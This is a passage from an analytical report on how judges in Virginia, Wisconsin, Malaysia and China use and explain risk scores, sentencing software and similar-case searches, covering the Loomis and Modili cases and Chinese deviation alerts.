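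A judge who writes "plea agreement" shows that the lawyers negotiated the sentence and the judge accepted it, but not why that sentence suited the defendant better than the one the guidelines recommended. The commission also lists "judicial discretion" among the most frequent reasons for leniency, which only restates that the judge was free to depart. An explanation can therefore satisfy the statute and still be of little use to anyone checking the decision.

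Most sentences need no written explanation because judges usually agree with the guidelines. In the year to June 2025, judges agreed with them in 81.4% of the 17,867 cases the commission analyzed, went below them in 9.6% and went above them in 9.0%. Agreement ranged from 68% in murder cases to 87% in fraud cases, and from 63.3% in the Arlington circuit to 89.7% around Radford. The commission attributes the variation between circuits partly to unusual cases and to differences in the programs available locally.

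That overall rate has stayed around 80% for more than a decade, but the definition of agreement changed in 2021. Judges ticked the new box in 17.8% of cases, and in just over half of those, a sentence that would have been a downward departure counted as agreement. Under the old definition, the rate would be about 72%. Some judges may go below the original range only because the box makes it easy, so the gap is not an exact measure of how judges' views changed. But part of today's agreement comes from the change in what counts as a departure.

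Judges agree with the risk recommendation much less often. The tool recommended an alternative for 49% of the 4,225 eligible defendants whose forms the commission received, and judges gave one to 49.3% of the defendants it recommended. About a third of the people who received an "alternative" were sentenced to jail for less than twelve months when the ordinary guidelines had recommended prison. The commission reports 88.4% agreement among all eligible defendants, but that figure doesn't measure how often judges follow the risk tool, because it also counts refusing the alternative as agreement.

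The recommended share has also risen far above the original target of 25%. The commission has proposed a new version for larceny and fraud, also due in July 2026, that would lower the share to about 27%. It drops gender and two measures of the defendant's legal history, and adds recent arrests and past felonies against people. It still counts youth heavily against a defendant, giving the most points to those under 21.

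### What the risk tool changed

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the most thorough evaluation, finds that judges responded to the risk assessment but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

One part of the study compares defendants just on either side of the cut-off, as Albright did for Kentucky. In the working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimate that recommending an alternative to incarceration made incarceration 6 percentage points less likely and shortened sentences by about 23%. So the tool influenced judges even though they could ignore it without giving a reason.

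The other main part estimates what adopting the tool did overall, with a difference-in-differences between eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. It uses about 64,600 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004. The *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) gives these estimates, adjusted for differences between cases:

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change | Standard error |
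|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +1.0 percentage point | 0.9 |
| Sentence length | about +4% | about 2% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | 0.5 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The appendix repeats the analysis with other time periods and comparison groups, and every estimate for the three outcomes is still a slight increase. The study therefore seems unlikely to have missed a large fall.

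The scores had an effect at the cut-off but not overall because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two roughly cancelled out. The longer sentences were not part of the plan, since a high score leaves the ordinary range unchanged. Judges may have read the absence of a recommendation for leniency as a warning.

Judges' refusals to follow the recommendations also limited what the tool could achieve. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated giving every low-risk defendant a sentence of zero, the estimated chance of incarceration fell by 19 percentage points. It fell by 7 points in a milder simulation, where low-risk defendants bound for prison received twelve months in jail instead and those bound for jail served no time.

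Age explains many of the refusals. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The appendix's estimates imply that young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, after allowing for differences between judges. Even so, the working paper finds that the tool's adoption raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. The departures seem to reflect disagreement about what young offenders deserve more than errors of prediction, and a requirement to give reasons would at least have recorded that disagreement.

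The findings on race give less reason to trust judges' discretion. In the same comparison, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others. The working paper finds no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although it can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most strongly to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges didn't have to explain why they refused an alternative, so it is hard to learn the reasons from the files.

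Judges also had some reason to doubt the scores. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the original tool gave the reoffender the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model, built with far more data, reached 59%. The commission reports about 70% for its proposed larceny and fraud tool, but on a different group of offenders. Over time, judges appeared to use the original tool less, as judges in Kentucky did with theirs.

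The tool for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, yet their average sentence fell after its introduction, nearly the opposite of what the legislature intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover for leniency, which is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

### Did written reasons make judges consistent?

Virginia's high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the guidelines changed how judges sentenced, because the guidelines were modeled on judges' past sentences. When the commission tested its proposed larceny worksheets against past cases, they recommended incarceration for 63.7% of defendants, and judges had incarcerated 63.1%. The average recommended term was 13.2 months, compared with 13.1 in practice. Most sentences would therefore match the recommendations even if judges sentenced as before and never opened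 the worksheets. If past sentences followed a bell curve, for example, a recommended range extending one standard deviation either side of the average would include about two-thirds of them.

Comparing sentences before and after 1995 also can't show whether the duty to explain changed sentencing, because that duty began at the same time as the new guidelines and the end of parole.

The best available comparison is between the two recommendations on the same paperwork. Judges leave the sentencing range, which they must explain in writing, in about 19% of cases, but they refuse an alternative recommended for a low-risk defendant, which they need not explain, about 51% of the time. Having to write a reason may discourage departures, but there are other possible explanations. The range reflects what judges already do, while following the risk tool would require them to change. The Equal Justice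 Initiative, a legal advocacy group, also says some judges reported that they had no diversion programs available, had not been trained to use the tool, or did not use the scores at all.

Garrett and Monahan, who argue for regulating how judges use risk assessment, found the same shortage when they and a colleague surveyed Virginia's judges. Strong majorities agreed that the risk of reoffending should count in sentencing eligible offenders and considered the available alternatives inadequate. In the researchers' sentencing data, judges and courts differed widely in how often they gave alternatives to low-risk offenders. So judges who mostly accepted the principle still applied the tool inconsistently, and requiring written reasons would not have created treatment places in a county that had none.

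A rule requiring judges to give written reasons for refusing low-risk offenders an alternative to incarceration might have shown where program places were lacking. If judges had to write "no program available" each time they refused for that reason, the commission could count those refusals by circuit and the legislature would know where to spend money. Most of the judges in the survey opposed such a rule. Virginia could still test it in a few circuits first, as it did with the risk tool in 1997.

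## Two defendants' challenges: Wisconsin and Malaysia

Virginia's appeal courts can't review how a judge used the sentencing guidelines, but higher courts in Wisconsin and the Malaysian state of Sabah each heard a defendant argue that the trial judge should not have used the software at all. Wisconsin's highest court rejected the argument but set conditions on the use of risk scores. In Sabah, the appeal judge shortened the sentence without giving reasons and did not rule on the objection.

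### A high score on all three scales

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

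The judge then ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS is a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from one to ten: for the period before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. Loomis's scores were high on all three.

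The background report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in determining the right sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

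Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the scores had violated his right to due process. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge had little idea how COMPAS worked and did not even know whether it compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

### Why the court rejected his arguments

Loomis argued first that he could not check the scores' accuracy. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors. Earlier courts had held that a judge may not base a sentence on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The justices replied that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. The assessment listed, for example, twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have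 corrected any wrong answer and argued that other facts made the scores misleading.

That gave him only part of what he needed. If two of the twelve arrests had been another man's, Loomis could have pointed out the error, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether correcting the count to ten would have lowered his scores. A defendant in Virginia, by contrast, can recalculate the score by redoing the addition on the worksheet.

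His second argument was that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence because it describes groups, as an insurer does when it prices risk among drivers. The corrections department acknowledges this problem in its own guidance. Someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. But they held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more information about the individual. They also noted that the department expects its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases, and they expected judges to use similar discretion.

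Third, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. Because of the trade secret, he and the state could not agree on how it does so. Loomis believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it compared each person with others of the same gender. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. It did not decide an equal protection claim because Loomis had not brought one, though that might have been a better basis for his objection.

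### Two duties that limit reliance

The court affirmed the sentence but created two duties for later cases. The first is that any background report containing a COMPAS assessment must include written warnings. Besides stating the limits on how judges may use the scores, these must tell the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
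- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
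- Northpointe did not develop the tool for sentencing.

The second duty falls on the judge, who must give reasons other than the COMPAS score that are enough by themselves to justify the sentence. This applies even when the sentence fits the score perfectly, so the rule is nearly the reverse of Virginia's, under which judges save work by agreeing with the guidelines. A Wisconsin judge can avoid the extra duty by not considering the score.

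The new duty probably adds little work, because Wisconsin judges already had to explain how a sentence serves its objectives, and a judge who did that properly would have met most of it. Judges also don't have to record how much the score counted, so the explanation is not a full reliance record.

Wisconsin judges also have no duty to consider the scores. The court noted that Kentucky and Washington require judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, at least when one is available, but its own ruling only permits Wisconsin judges to do so. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that the ruling allows judges to consider a score but not to rely on one. She used dictionary definitions, under which to "rely" is to depend on something and to "consider" is to observe or weigh it.

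The limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison, but may use it to divert a low-risk offender from prison, and to assess whether an offender "can be supervised safely and effectively in the community", as long as it is not the determinative factor. For a defendant like Loomis, being unfit for supervision in the community means going to prison. The two rules are consistent only if "determine" means "decide without other reasons", a reading that makes the ban much weaker than it sounds.

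### Would the sentence have been the same?

At a hearing after sentencing, the trial judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and that the scores had only reinforced a conclusion the other factors already supported. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight".

This may well be true of Loomis. The judge did not believe his account of the shooting and had warned him that the dropped charges would be a serious aggravating factor. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defense would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

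But showing that other factors support a sentence does not show that the score had no effect on it. Judges have wide discretion within the legal maximum, and Loomis's record and the dropped charges could perhaps have justified four years in confinement, or six, or eight. If the scores had moved the judge from four years to six, the list of other factors would have been the same.

The only direct evidence of whether the tool influenced the sentence was the judge's own statement, made while defending the sentence against a challenge. A judge can be sincere and still be wrong, because people don't reliably notice anchoring in themselves. In Virginia, the risk tool's recommendations led to shorter sentences near the cut-off, but most of those judges could presumably have named other factors that supported each sentence.

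The other factors also weren't fully independent of the scores. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and two of the judge's main reasons were Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision. If a judge reads about twelve arrests and then treats a high score based partly on those arrests as a second opinion, the judge counts some of the same facts twice.

A judge could offer better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS pages, though the court did not require this. Any later change would then be visible, although the judge might have made it for other reasons.

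The ruling may even discourage candor. Suppose a judge is torn between probation and prison, and a high score settles the matter. A judge who admits this in court comes close to saying that the score was the determinative factor, which the ruling forbids. It is safer to say that the score confirmed what the other factors had already shown. Wisconsin's rule thus gives judges a reason to play down a score's influence, whereas Kentucky's and Virginia's give them a reason to follow a recommendation. As a result, Wisconsin judges' explanations are less useful for learning how much the scores matter.

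But the same difficulty arises with everything a judge hears before sentencing, such as a victim's anger or a prosecutor's proposed term, and appeal courts don't normally ask for proof that each had no effect. The court could have avoided the problem only by keeping risk scores from sentencing judges. Judges then couldn't have used the scores for the purpose the court found most promising, which is identifying low-risk people who don't need to be in prison.

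### Do the warnings help?

The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. It cited law professor Cecelia Klingele's argument that officials who don't know the limits of these tools are likely to misuse them.

Loomis's own case gives some reason to doubt that warnings keep scores out of judges' reasons, though one case can't show that they generally fail. His background report already carried an explicit warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor used them that way anyway, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation.

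The new warnings also don't explain how judges should apply them. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders, and then sees a score of eight for a Black defendant, doesn't know whether to treat it as a seven, a five or an eight. The opinion itself contains more useful information. A New York study found that the general reoffending scale was 71% accurate. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. The news organization ProPublica analyzed 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe disputes this finding. The court declined to endorse any of these studies, and the required warnings include none of their figures.

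Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but also wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant on the record. Judges can ignore a standard warning, but they would have to consider the issues it raises to write such an evaluation, at least until the evaluations became standard too. She also doubted that the justices understood COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court refused to accept a brief from Northpointe when, she wrote, it "needed all the help it could get."

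The warnings will also go out of date. The court wanted them updated regularly as new studies appeared, and mentioned that a Wisconsin validation study would make one of them obsolete, but it didn't assign anyone to make the changes.

Accounts of the ruling emphasized different points. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) focused on the warnings the court required. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by COMPAS's vendor, equivant, said the ruling "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing". Wisconsin Appeals' *2015-16 Term*, a digest of Wisconsin cases, pointed out that COMPAS's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing.

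### Malaysia: ten months at 54.31%

On February 19, 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, sentenced two men with the help of software that recommended sentences. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reports that courts in Sabah and neighboring Sarawak were using the software for two offenses, drug possession and rape, to make sentences more equal. Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, developed it using the courts' records from 2014 to 2019.

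According to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*, Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun entered the defendant's occupation, marital status, age and previous convictions, and the weight of the drug, into the software. One of the two men, Denis Modili, had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. According to a 2022 article in *INSAF*, the Malaysian Bar's journal, the software recommended ten months in prison, with a calculated probability of 54.31%. The magistrate had the recommendation read to Modili and the system explained to him, then took his guilty plea again to make sure it was unequivocal.

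It is not clear what the 54.31% measured. According to *Bread & Kaya 27* (Foong, 2021), a lawyer's review of Malaysian technology cases, the magistrate explained in the judgment that the software gives one percentage for a fine and another for imprisonment, and recommends whichever is higher. If so, it only slightly favored imprisonment for Modili, with a fine at about 46%. But if the figure was the probability of a ten-month term among all possible sentences, the prediction was fairly confident. His lawyer would have had a much stronger argument for a fine under the first reading. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the case, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesize about the system's components from what the judgment disclosed.

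The second man sentenced that day had 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much as Modili, and received nine months, according to Gempak, an entertainment site that retold a newspaper's account. SoyaCincau (2020), a technology news site, reports that the software had also recommended nine months. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offense, which may explain why the software recommended a longer sentence for him. However, neither man could see how much weight the software had given each fact.

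### The objection that no court decided

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that using the software violated Article 5 of the Federal Constitution, which protects personal liberty, and Article 8, which guarantees equality before the law. Ismail also argued that the recommendation would prejudice the defendant by influencing the outcome. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the court should consider only the material presented in the courtroom. The past cases behind the recommendation were not presented there, so Ismail had no chance to argue that they differed from Modili's.

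The magistrate replied that the constitutional question was for a higher court. She treated the recommendation as a guideline that she could follow or not, and sentenced Modili to twelve months, two more than recommended. Her reasons included the very high number of drug cases in the area and the need to deter others.

Modili appealed to the High Court, which cut the sentence to six months. Foong reports that the appeal judge gave no reason for the reduction and did not address the constitutional question. Magistrates therefore could not tell whether the judge thought the ten months the software recommended was too harsh, disagreed with the magistrate about deterrence or saw something special in Modili's circumstances. The Chief Judge for the two states had said that the system's constitutionality was a matter to test in court, so the appeal was a missed opportunity to test it.

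The magistrate's written judgment is the more useful record because it sets out the kinds of facts the software needed, what it recommended and why she imposed a higher sentence. That is more than the Wisconsin court requires of a judge, but she appears to have included this detail by choice. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) finds no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings in Malaysia, so a magistrate's duties to record or explain come from general law.

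### How often judges followed it

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, analyzed early cases in the two states. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that judges had followed the recommendation in only a third of them. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. The institute also considered five years of data a limited basis for the software. It welcomed the developer's decision to remove race from the variables but warned that this did not make the system perfect.

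The institute's report came out in 2020, so it covers the first months of use at most. Still, a rate of one in three is low for software meant to make sentences more consistent, and it doesn't suggest that judges were accepting recommendations automatically. Ismail feared that less experienced magistrates would do so later. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran. Departures from the recommendations don't rule out anchoring, since a magistrate who raises a recommended ten months to twelve may still have started from the ten.

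For *Seeing Eye to AI*, a New Zealand law dissertation, Mohd Nizam (2021) interviewed members of the two states' court committee on AI. They reported that magistrates consulted the system in more than 90% of cases, though by then it was used only for drug possession. The two figures come from different periods, but they show why an administrator who only counts how often judges open the software learns little about its influence on sentences.

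From July 2021, courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam began using a version that covered 20 common offenses. The Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines and had no chance to collect comments from criminal lawyers. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that recommendations in the peninsula's courts were based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, across the South China Sea. This is much the same problem as COMPAS's national sample, but no Malaysian court has ordered a warning about it.

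Two later cases show judges still treating the recommendation as a reference point. In 2021, the software recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for a man who had caused hurt, and a Kuala Lumpur magistrate fined him 1,800. In 2025, the High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, heard an appeal from a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate had imposed the ten months that the software recommended, and the man argued that this was excessive. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had correctly applied the principles of sentencing. As in Loomis's case, the judge's other reasons were enough to uphold a sentence that matched the software's output.

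The 2025 appeal suggests that the system remained in use after its trial period, which officials had planned to end in April 2022. Its legal status remains unclear. Malaysia's government is preparing a general AI bill, but the published plans do not cover criminal procedure. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes an ongoing project to find out what the people who work with the software think of it.

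### What each defendant could see and contest

| | Loomis | Modili |
|---|---|---|
| Facts behind the output | 21 listed answers about his record, plus an interview | Drug weight, age, occupation, marital status, earlier convictions |
| Output | Three risk scores from 1 to 10 | Ten months in prison, at 54.31% |
| How the facts produced the output | Trade secret | Confidential |
| Comparison group | A national sample | Sabah and Sarawak cases, 2014–2019 |
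| Ruling on the constitutional objection | Rejected, with conditions for future cases | None |

Both men could correct the facts but not check the calculation. They also needed different information to contest the outputs. A risk score is a prediction about the defendant, so Loomis could answer it with evidence about himself, such as a job offer or a completed treatment program. The recommendation in Modili's case mainly summarized what other judges had done, so his lawyer needed to know which past cases it came from and how they differed from Modili's. The courts already had those cases in their database, and a list of the ten closest would probably have helped the defense more than the software's code.

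The committee told Mohd Nizam that the courts planned to take over ownership of the model so that defendants could see how it worked. She points out that access alone does not provide transparency, because a defendant may be unable to understand a complex model even after seeing it. Any legal right to an explanation, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, would face the same difficulty. She suggests holding explanations of software to the standard that courts already set for human judges. The High Court judge who halved Modili's sentence without giving a reason would not have met that standard.

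## China: searches for similar cases and alerts about unusual judgments

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. China's national rules at the time were much narrower. The reported rule would have combined Kentucky's duty to consider a tool's output with Virginia's duty to explain departures, and applied both to tens of millions of cases a year. Some Chinese courts do make judges justify unusual judgments to their superiors, which is close to the reported duty to explain rejections.

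### The claim and its source

Chen based the newspaper story *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* on a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, the director of the Supreme People's Court's information center, and colleagues. Their paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), explains how China connects tens of thousands of separate court information systems. It appeared in an engineering journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*, and mostly covers design methods, data standards and performance indicators. It supports some of the newspaper's claims, but not the two that matter most here.

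| Newspaper report | Journal article |
|---|---|
| AI has a role in every verdict | The systems reach every judge's desktop and can assist in nearly the whole process |
| AI cut judges' average workload by over a third | The systems can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30% |
| The software alters perceived errors in a verdict | "Intelligent error correction" for judicial documents |
| Judges must consult AI in every case | No such duty |
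| Judges must explain a rejection in writing | No such duty |

Judges can have a tool on their desktops without being required to use it. The article's nearest equivalent to "every case" is a figure for data collection. Since August 2015, the central data platform has held information on close to 100% of the country's court cases, but a court can upload a case without the judge ever having looked at a recommendation.

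The article also gives reasons to doubt that a uniform duty existed. Each court pays for its own systems and is the first to decide what they should do, so judges in different places had different tools to consult. Xu and colleagues list 65 indicators for evaluating the systems, including delays, bandwidth and user satisfaction, but not how often judges accept a recommendation. If the Supreme People's Court had been collecting written explanations for every rejection, its information center would probably have counted them.

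Still, an engineering article could easily leave out a legal duty, so its silence isn't proof. The court's published rules are better evidence.

### When judges had to search for similar cases

The nearest national rule in July 2022 was a set of guiding opinions that the Supreme People's Court had issued two years earlier, in force from July 31, 2020. The aim, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), was to make judicial decisions more consistent. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search*, a commentary on the main articles, lists four situations in which a judge must search for similar earlier cases:

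1. Someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of the division's judges or to the court's adjudication committee.
2. The relevant legal principles are unclear or conflict with each other.
3. The court's president or a division head orders a search as part of supervising the judge.
4. Other relevant situations arise.

A judge deciding a routine theft case under a clear statute therefore had no general duty to search. But the fourth situation is open-ended. Lu Xu argues in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (2025) that this flexibility and the broad scope of internal supervision quickly made searching an integral part of judges' work.

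The judge in charge of the case does the search and is responsible for its accuracy. A similar case is one that a court has finally decided, with similar facts, points of dispute or legal issues. The judge looks first among the "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits for the lower courts to follow. If none fits, the judge searches the Supreme People's Court's other published cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally judgments from the court one level above and the judge's own court. The judge can stop at the first level that has a match. Except among guiding cases, judges give priority to cases from the past three years.

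Searching for similar cases does not require AI. A judge can search by keyword, look up cases linked to a particular article of law, or use software that matches the case file to earlier ones. The search returns past judgments, which the judge still has to read and compare. It does not recommend an outcome.

Software can blur that distinction by summarizing the matches. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes tools for drunk-driving cases that display the average sentence in past "similar" cases after the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level. The judge may disregard this average, but a judge who sees it before deciding can anchor on it, as with the recommended term in Malaysia.

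### A report that the parties can't read

The judge must write up the search, either in the trial report (an internal account of the case) or in a separate search report. The write-up must say which platform the judge used, how they searched and how they used the results. It is a reliance record, since the judge must complete it whether or not the judgment follows the earlier cases. It contains more than a Kentucky judge's two words on the phone or a Wisconsin judge's statement that other factors supported the sentence.

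But trial reports are confidential, so the parties and their lawyers normally don't know what the search found and can't check whether the judge missed or misread a case.

The parties can also get an answer by citing a case themselves. If a prosecutor or party cites a guiding case, the court must state in the reasoning of its judgment whether it referred to that case and why. For any other case, the judge can respond in the judgment or more informally, for instance orally at the hearing, which leaves an appeal court less to examine. The Supreme People's Court Monitor predicted that judges would mostly respond orally to reduce their own risk under the rules that hold them accountable for their decisions.

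The stronger duty, to answer in writing, applies to very few cases. By May 2024 there were 229 guiding cases across all of Chinese law. Lu Xu reports that 2,215 cases referred to a guiding case in 2020, or about one in 13,000 of the 28.7 million cases that Chinese courts resolved that year. By the end of 2022, more than half of China's courts had never cited a guiding case in a judgment. Other research suggests that judges rely on guiding cases many times more often without citing them than with a citation. If so, published judgments don't reliably show how much earlier cases influence decisions.

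Commentators also disagree about how far judges must follow a guiding case once they find one. According to China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), which reproduces an item from the Supreme People's Court's English website, judges "must comply" with guiding cases. Many English-language writers translate the verb in the Chinese rules, *canzhao*, as "refer to". Lu Xu prefers "consult and follow", and points out that the rules use a weaker verb for all other similar cases, which judges may consult. But after examining more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021, Lu Xu concludes that guiding cases don't bind courts in practice.

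### A broader duty to search, from 2024

The Supreme People's Court later adopted a rule that more closely resembles the newspaper's claim. In February 2024 it launched the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases for judges and the public, and in May it published procedures for using it. Under Article 19, as translated by Wininger (2024) in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, courts at all levels "shall search the case database" when hearing a case and must refer to similar cases in it when deciding.

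Read literally, the duty covers every case. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, reads it more narrowly, as a duty to use the database when carrying out a similar-case search. On that reading, the 2020 guidance still determines when a search is necessary, and the new procedures only add the database to the places judges must look. The experienced judges whom Finder informally surveyed said they consult the database because they have to and because it helps with similar cases.

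Even on the broader reading, judges have to search a small database of cases, not consult an AI recommendation. The database held 4,338 cases in late 2024 and, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases*, 5,216 "reference cases" a year later. The procedures generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal issue. Yan Jianguo, a lawyer and member of the national legislature, has urged the court to improve the search system with AI-powered filtering and personalized recommendations, China Daily reports. If the court did so, a duty to search the database would be much closer to a duty to consult AI, even if the wording of Article 19 stayed the same.

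The new procedures also require a court to respond in the reasoning of its judgment when a prosecutor, party or lawyer relies on a case from the database. This extends the duty to respond in writing from a few hundred guiding cases to several thousand that anyone with an account can look up. Judges may adopt the reasoning of a database case but may not cite the case as the legal basis for their decision.

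Courts must also consider the use of database cases when they evaluate the quality of judges' work, which gives judges a reason to use the database. Several of the judges in Finder's survey said it held too few cases in each area of law for a proper comparison. One found the summaries too abstract, with too many facts left out, and said the lack of party names and case numbers made the original case hard to find. A judge who expects an evaluation but can't find a close match may use a loose one.

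### AI output as a reference only

*The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, most clearly contradicts the newspaper's version. Under Article 5, AI may not replace the judge in making decisions, however far the technology advances. AI results are "for supplemental references only". Users have the right to decide whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time, and judicial accountability "ultimately falls on the decision-maker".

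The court issued these opinions on December 8, 2022, almost five months after the newspaper report, so they can't show that the claim was false when it appeared. But they show that a general duty to consult AI would have been contrary to national policy from that December on. A judge who has the right to decline the tool has no duty to consult it, and none of the other four duties that a legislature could attach to it.

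Article 6 of the opinions calls for the results of AI applications to be traceable, and for developers to open their systems to examination and evaluation by the relevant authorities. These requirements apply to the technology, but the opinions don't require a judge to record what the software recommended or whether it affected the judgment.

Article 10 is in tension with the right to decline in Article 5. It directs courts to support the development of software that warns when judgments deviate from the usual standards. The same article covers software for detecting procedural irregularities and preventing corruption, which suggests that the warnings are meant as a management tool. If a court's leaders run the warning system, they are arguably its users, and the judge whose draft it checks may have no right to turn it off.

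### How a deviation alert works

Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a March 2026 summary of research based on fieldwork and documents, describes what happens when a court uses such warnings. The University of Oxford adds some technical detail about the platform of the high court in Jiangsu, a province on the east coast. Together they suggest the following sequence:

1. The judge drafts a judgment.
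2. The software compares the draft with earlier rulings or with the court's internal guidelines. In Jiangsu, it takes material from the case file, predicts a sentence, and calculates how far the judge's sentence differs from the prediction.
3. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the software displays a warning. Some platforms also propose a correction.
4. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before going ahead. The alternative is to change the draft.

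Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software issues a warning when a draft sentence differs from the predicted one by at least 30%. It predicts 24 months for a burglary, but the judge drafts a sentence of 36 because the victim was elderly and alone. The difference is 50%, so the judge gets a warning and must persuade a superior to accept the sentence. A sentence of 31 months would differ by only 29% and avoid the review. A judge who believes 36 months is right but has forty other files waiting may well choose 31 to save time.

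A threshold of this kind would also be much stricter for minor crimes. An eight-month sentence would trigger the warning if the prediction were six months, while a judge could impose almost thirteen years without a warning if the prediction were ten years.

The process records only departures, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. It puts more pressure on the judge than Virginia's version, for two reasons. First, the judge can't proceed without giving an explanation, whereas a Virginia judge explains a sentence already decided, which stands even if the explanation is missing. Second, the explanation goes to the judge's supervisors in the same court, not to an appeal court or the public. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

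Alerts have reasonable arguments in their favor. A judge who accidentally types 30 months instead of 3, or who has taken a bribe to be lenient, is likely to produce an unusual sentence, and a warning before judgment can prevent the harm instead of leaving it to an appeal. A defendant also has a fair complaint if he gets twice the sentence of another with the same record and offense because they were assigned different judges. And Chinese courts already supervised their judges. Under the 2020 guidance, for example, a court president could order a search for similar cases without any software.

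But the software makes more supervision practical. A court president can read only a few drafts a week, while a program can compare all of them with earlier judgments. Luo quotes a provincial high court describing this as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". The program measures only whether a judgment is unusual, not whether it is wrong, so it warns a judge who departs from a harsh local pattern for a good reason but not the judges who follow it.

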